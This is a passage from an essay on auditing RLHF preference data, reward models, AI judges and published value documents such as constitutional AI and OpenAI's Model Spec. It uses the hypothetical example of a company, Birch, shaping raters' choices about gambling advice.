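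These percentages describe what the conversations are about more than what raters preferred. For Anthropic's data, the classifier labelled both the chosen and the rejected conversations, so the combined totals would stay the same if someone reversed every choice. This kind of audit could therefore miss Birch's paragraph completely. It can still show that a dataset hardly touches on justice, which is useful to know if the model will answer questions about justice.

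*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to infer principles from raters' choices. An AI model reads pairs of answers and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then merges similar principles, tests how well each one predicts the choices, and keeps the best. Some of the resulting principles would embarrass a designer. Preferring the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of the relevant choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and 58% in PRISM. Preferring neutrality to information matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but 41% on Chatbot Arena.

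Findeis and colleagues stress that several lists of principles may fit the same data equally well, and that a principle can predict raters' choices even if no rater chose for that reason. The method might extract "prefer the response that discourages gambling" from Birch's data, but it wouldn't show whether raters already held that principle or got it from the paragraph. Running it separately on the choices of primed and unprimed raters would help if Birch had kept an unprimed group and published both sets of choices.

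*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit of seven datasets, also examines what raters had to choose between. It first finds features on which the paired answers differ, then estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered that chance by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A company that mixes these datasets is training its model on conflicting preferences about refusals, and the resulting "human preferences" will depend on how much of each dataset it uses.

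Designers can also influence raters by choosing which answers they compare, and control groups can miss this. PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, which on topics like abortion differed mainly in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so people could choose between different outlooks. If Birch offered its raters only pairs in which both answers recommended a spending limit, no one could vote against caution, even if Birch gave them no paragraph to read first. An outsider could detect this from the answers alone.

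Movva and colleagues also relabelled LMArena examples in which users had voted against refusals, and the resulting model scored 37% higher on a safety test with no loss in general performance. Relabelling overrides people's choices more directly than priming does, but it leaves the original votes on record, so others can compare them with the new labels.

Even a perfect description of the training data wouldn't fully describe the reward model. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open-source reward model trained partly on Anthropic's comparisons and found that, in 26% of pairs, it gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected. GPT-4's choice often matched the reward model's in these cases, so some of the human labels may be careless mistakes. Auditors who want to know what a company's model learned need access to the reward model as well as the raters' choices.

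### What companies tell outsiders about raters

An outsider could more simply read the instructions that raters received, which some companies have published. OpenAI printed much of its guidance for InstructGPT, and Anthropic released excerpts from its own in 2022. The early Gemini reports and D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth's review of OpenAI's documents suggest that disclosure has been patchy since then. Coyne adds that technical reports often omit some or all of the reasons for choices about raters. Those reasons matter because two companies could issue the same instructions for different purposes.

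Researchers who collect labels can report some of this using *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), which adapts 12 questions from a list for business executives. The questions ask, for example, whether workers can see other people's answers, whether they have a financial reason to answer one way, and whether they might judge later items against an early one. Designers should ideally go through the list before collecting data, when they can still change the task, but they can also use it afterwards to document the data's limitations. When Draws and colleagues reviewed three years of papers from a leading crowdsourcing conference, they found that cognitive biases could have affected most of the studies but that researchers seldom reported them.

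The checklist suits tasks with a correct answer, and its running example is judging whether a product is relevant to a search for "paella pan". One of its questions is whether workers might be swayed by how much they like an item, but in preference data, how much raters like an answer is often what the designer wants to know. The questions also concern the workers' errors more than the designer's aims. A version for RLHF should cover which answer the designer hoped to get, what raters read before they started, and how many other versions of that text the designer tried.

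### Publishing the values instead

A company could avoid much of the dispute by writing down the values it wants and training the model on them. Anthropic did this in 2022 with constitutional AI, in which an AI model judges responses by written principles, and its judgments train a reward model much as raters' choices do. The principles then clearly come from the company rather than the raters, so people who dislike them know who is responsible.

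Coyne describes the method as a mixture in which designers extend their own judgment by writing the principles, and the AI model supplies a kind of evidence about what words like "harmful" mean, drawn from the vast amount of human writing it has learned from. That evidence is not fully independent, because the AI judge has usually been through training in which some company decided what to reward. A judge that has learned to rate writers of African American English as less intelligent, as most of the models in Törnberg's tests did, may carry that bias into how it applies a principle of fairness.

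The same principles can also lead to different decisions when different models apply them. Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in a set of human comparisons and had GPT-4o write principles to fit the reversed choices. When GPT-4o judged new pairs by these principles, it matched 66% of the reversed choices, against 27% without them. GPT-3.5-Turbo, using the same principles, did no better than chance. A written value may therefore have little effect when it conflicts with a model's habits, and someone reading the text wouldn't know. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, a 2026 audit of AI judges, likewise found that answers depended on how the researchers asked and which model they used. It recommends checking AI judgments against human ones where possible, but leaves open whether people would answer the same questions more consistently.

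AI judges are easier for an outsider to test than human raters. A researcher can run the same judge on the same answers with and without a principle, as often as necessary, and earlier runs don't affect later ones. The runs without the principle serve as a control group, but the outsider needs access to the judge and the exact prompt as well as the published principles.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a longer document of this kind. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains that a public text lets people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a fault, and forces the company to make changes explicit. In one example in the Spec, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. Many people would disagree, but they can see that OpenAI made the decision. If Alder published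 a similar example about betting tips, its users would learn more about its values than they could from any summary of raters' choices.

OpenAI also says that the Spec isn't a full account of training or of every internal policy, and that its models don't yet fully follow it. Training can lag behind the text, teach something that conflicts with it, or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. A reader of the Spec therefore learns what OpenAI is aiming for, but not what raters or AI judges rewarded during training.

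The October 2026 version leaves more to interpretation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company dropped much of the detailed guidance on style but still writes the Spec and sets its boundaries. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI still acknowledges in the new text that models in use don't fully reflect it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), likens the update to Anthropic's use of a written constitution and adds that OpenAI is looking for new training methods to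 help models absorb the principles.

Two people could accept all five values and still disagree about betting advice. Respect for human agency favours giving the tips, while care and harm minimisation favour suggesting a limit. Worked examples could show which should prevail, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a reader or a model what to do in hard cases. When no example settles a case, the decision is left to the model, and its interpretation of "care" depends on training that the public can't see.

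A company could exploit that. Suppose Birch replaces its raters with an AI judge and publishes the principle "Choose the response that shows the most care for the user." It tries twenty versions of the surrounding prompt, keeps the one that most often favours spending limits, and announces that the judge rated limits as more caring. Birch would again have arranged a result and attributed it elsewhere, this time to a machine. Its own preference would be much harder to disguise if the published principle were "Discourage gambling."

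So a public document reveals the values it states precisely, while the rest stay hidden in how people or models interpret it. Outsiders can partly uncover those by testing the model on cases. OpenAI released tests of this kind with its March explanation, partly to check whether models interpret the Spec as the company intends. Those tests resemble the gold labels that companies use to check raters, since OpenAI wrote both the rules and the cases. Critics who want to know what "care" has come to mean would have to write their own cases, including some on questions where the company would rather not be specific.
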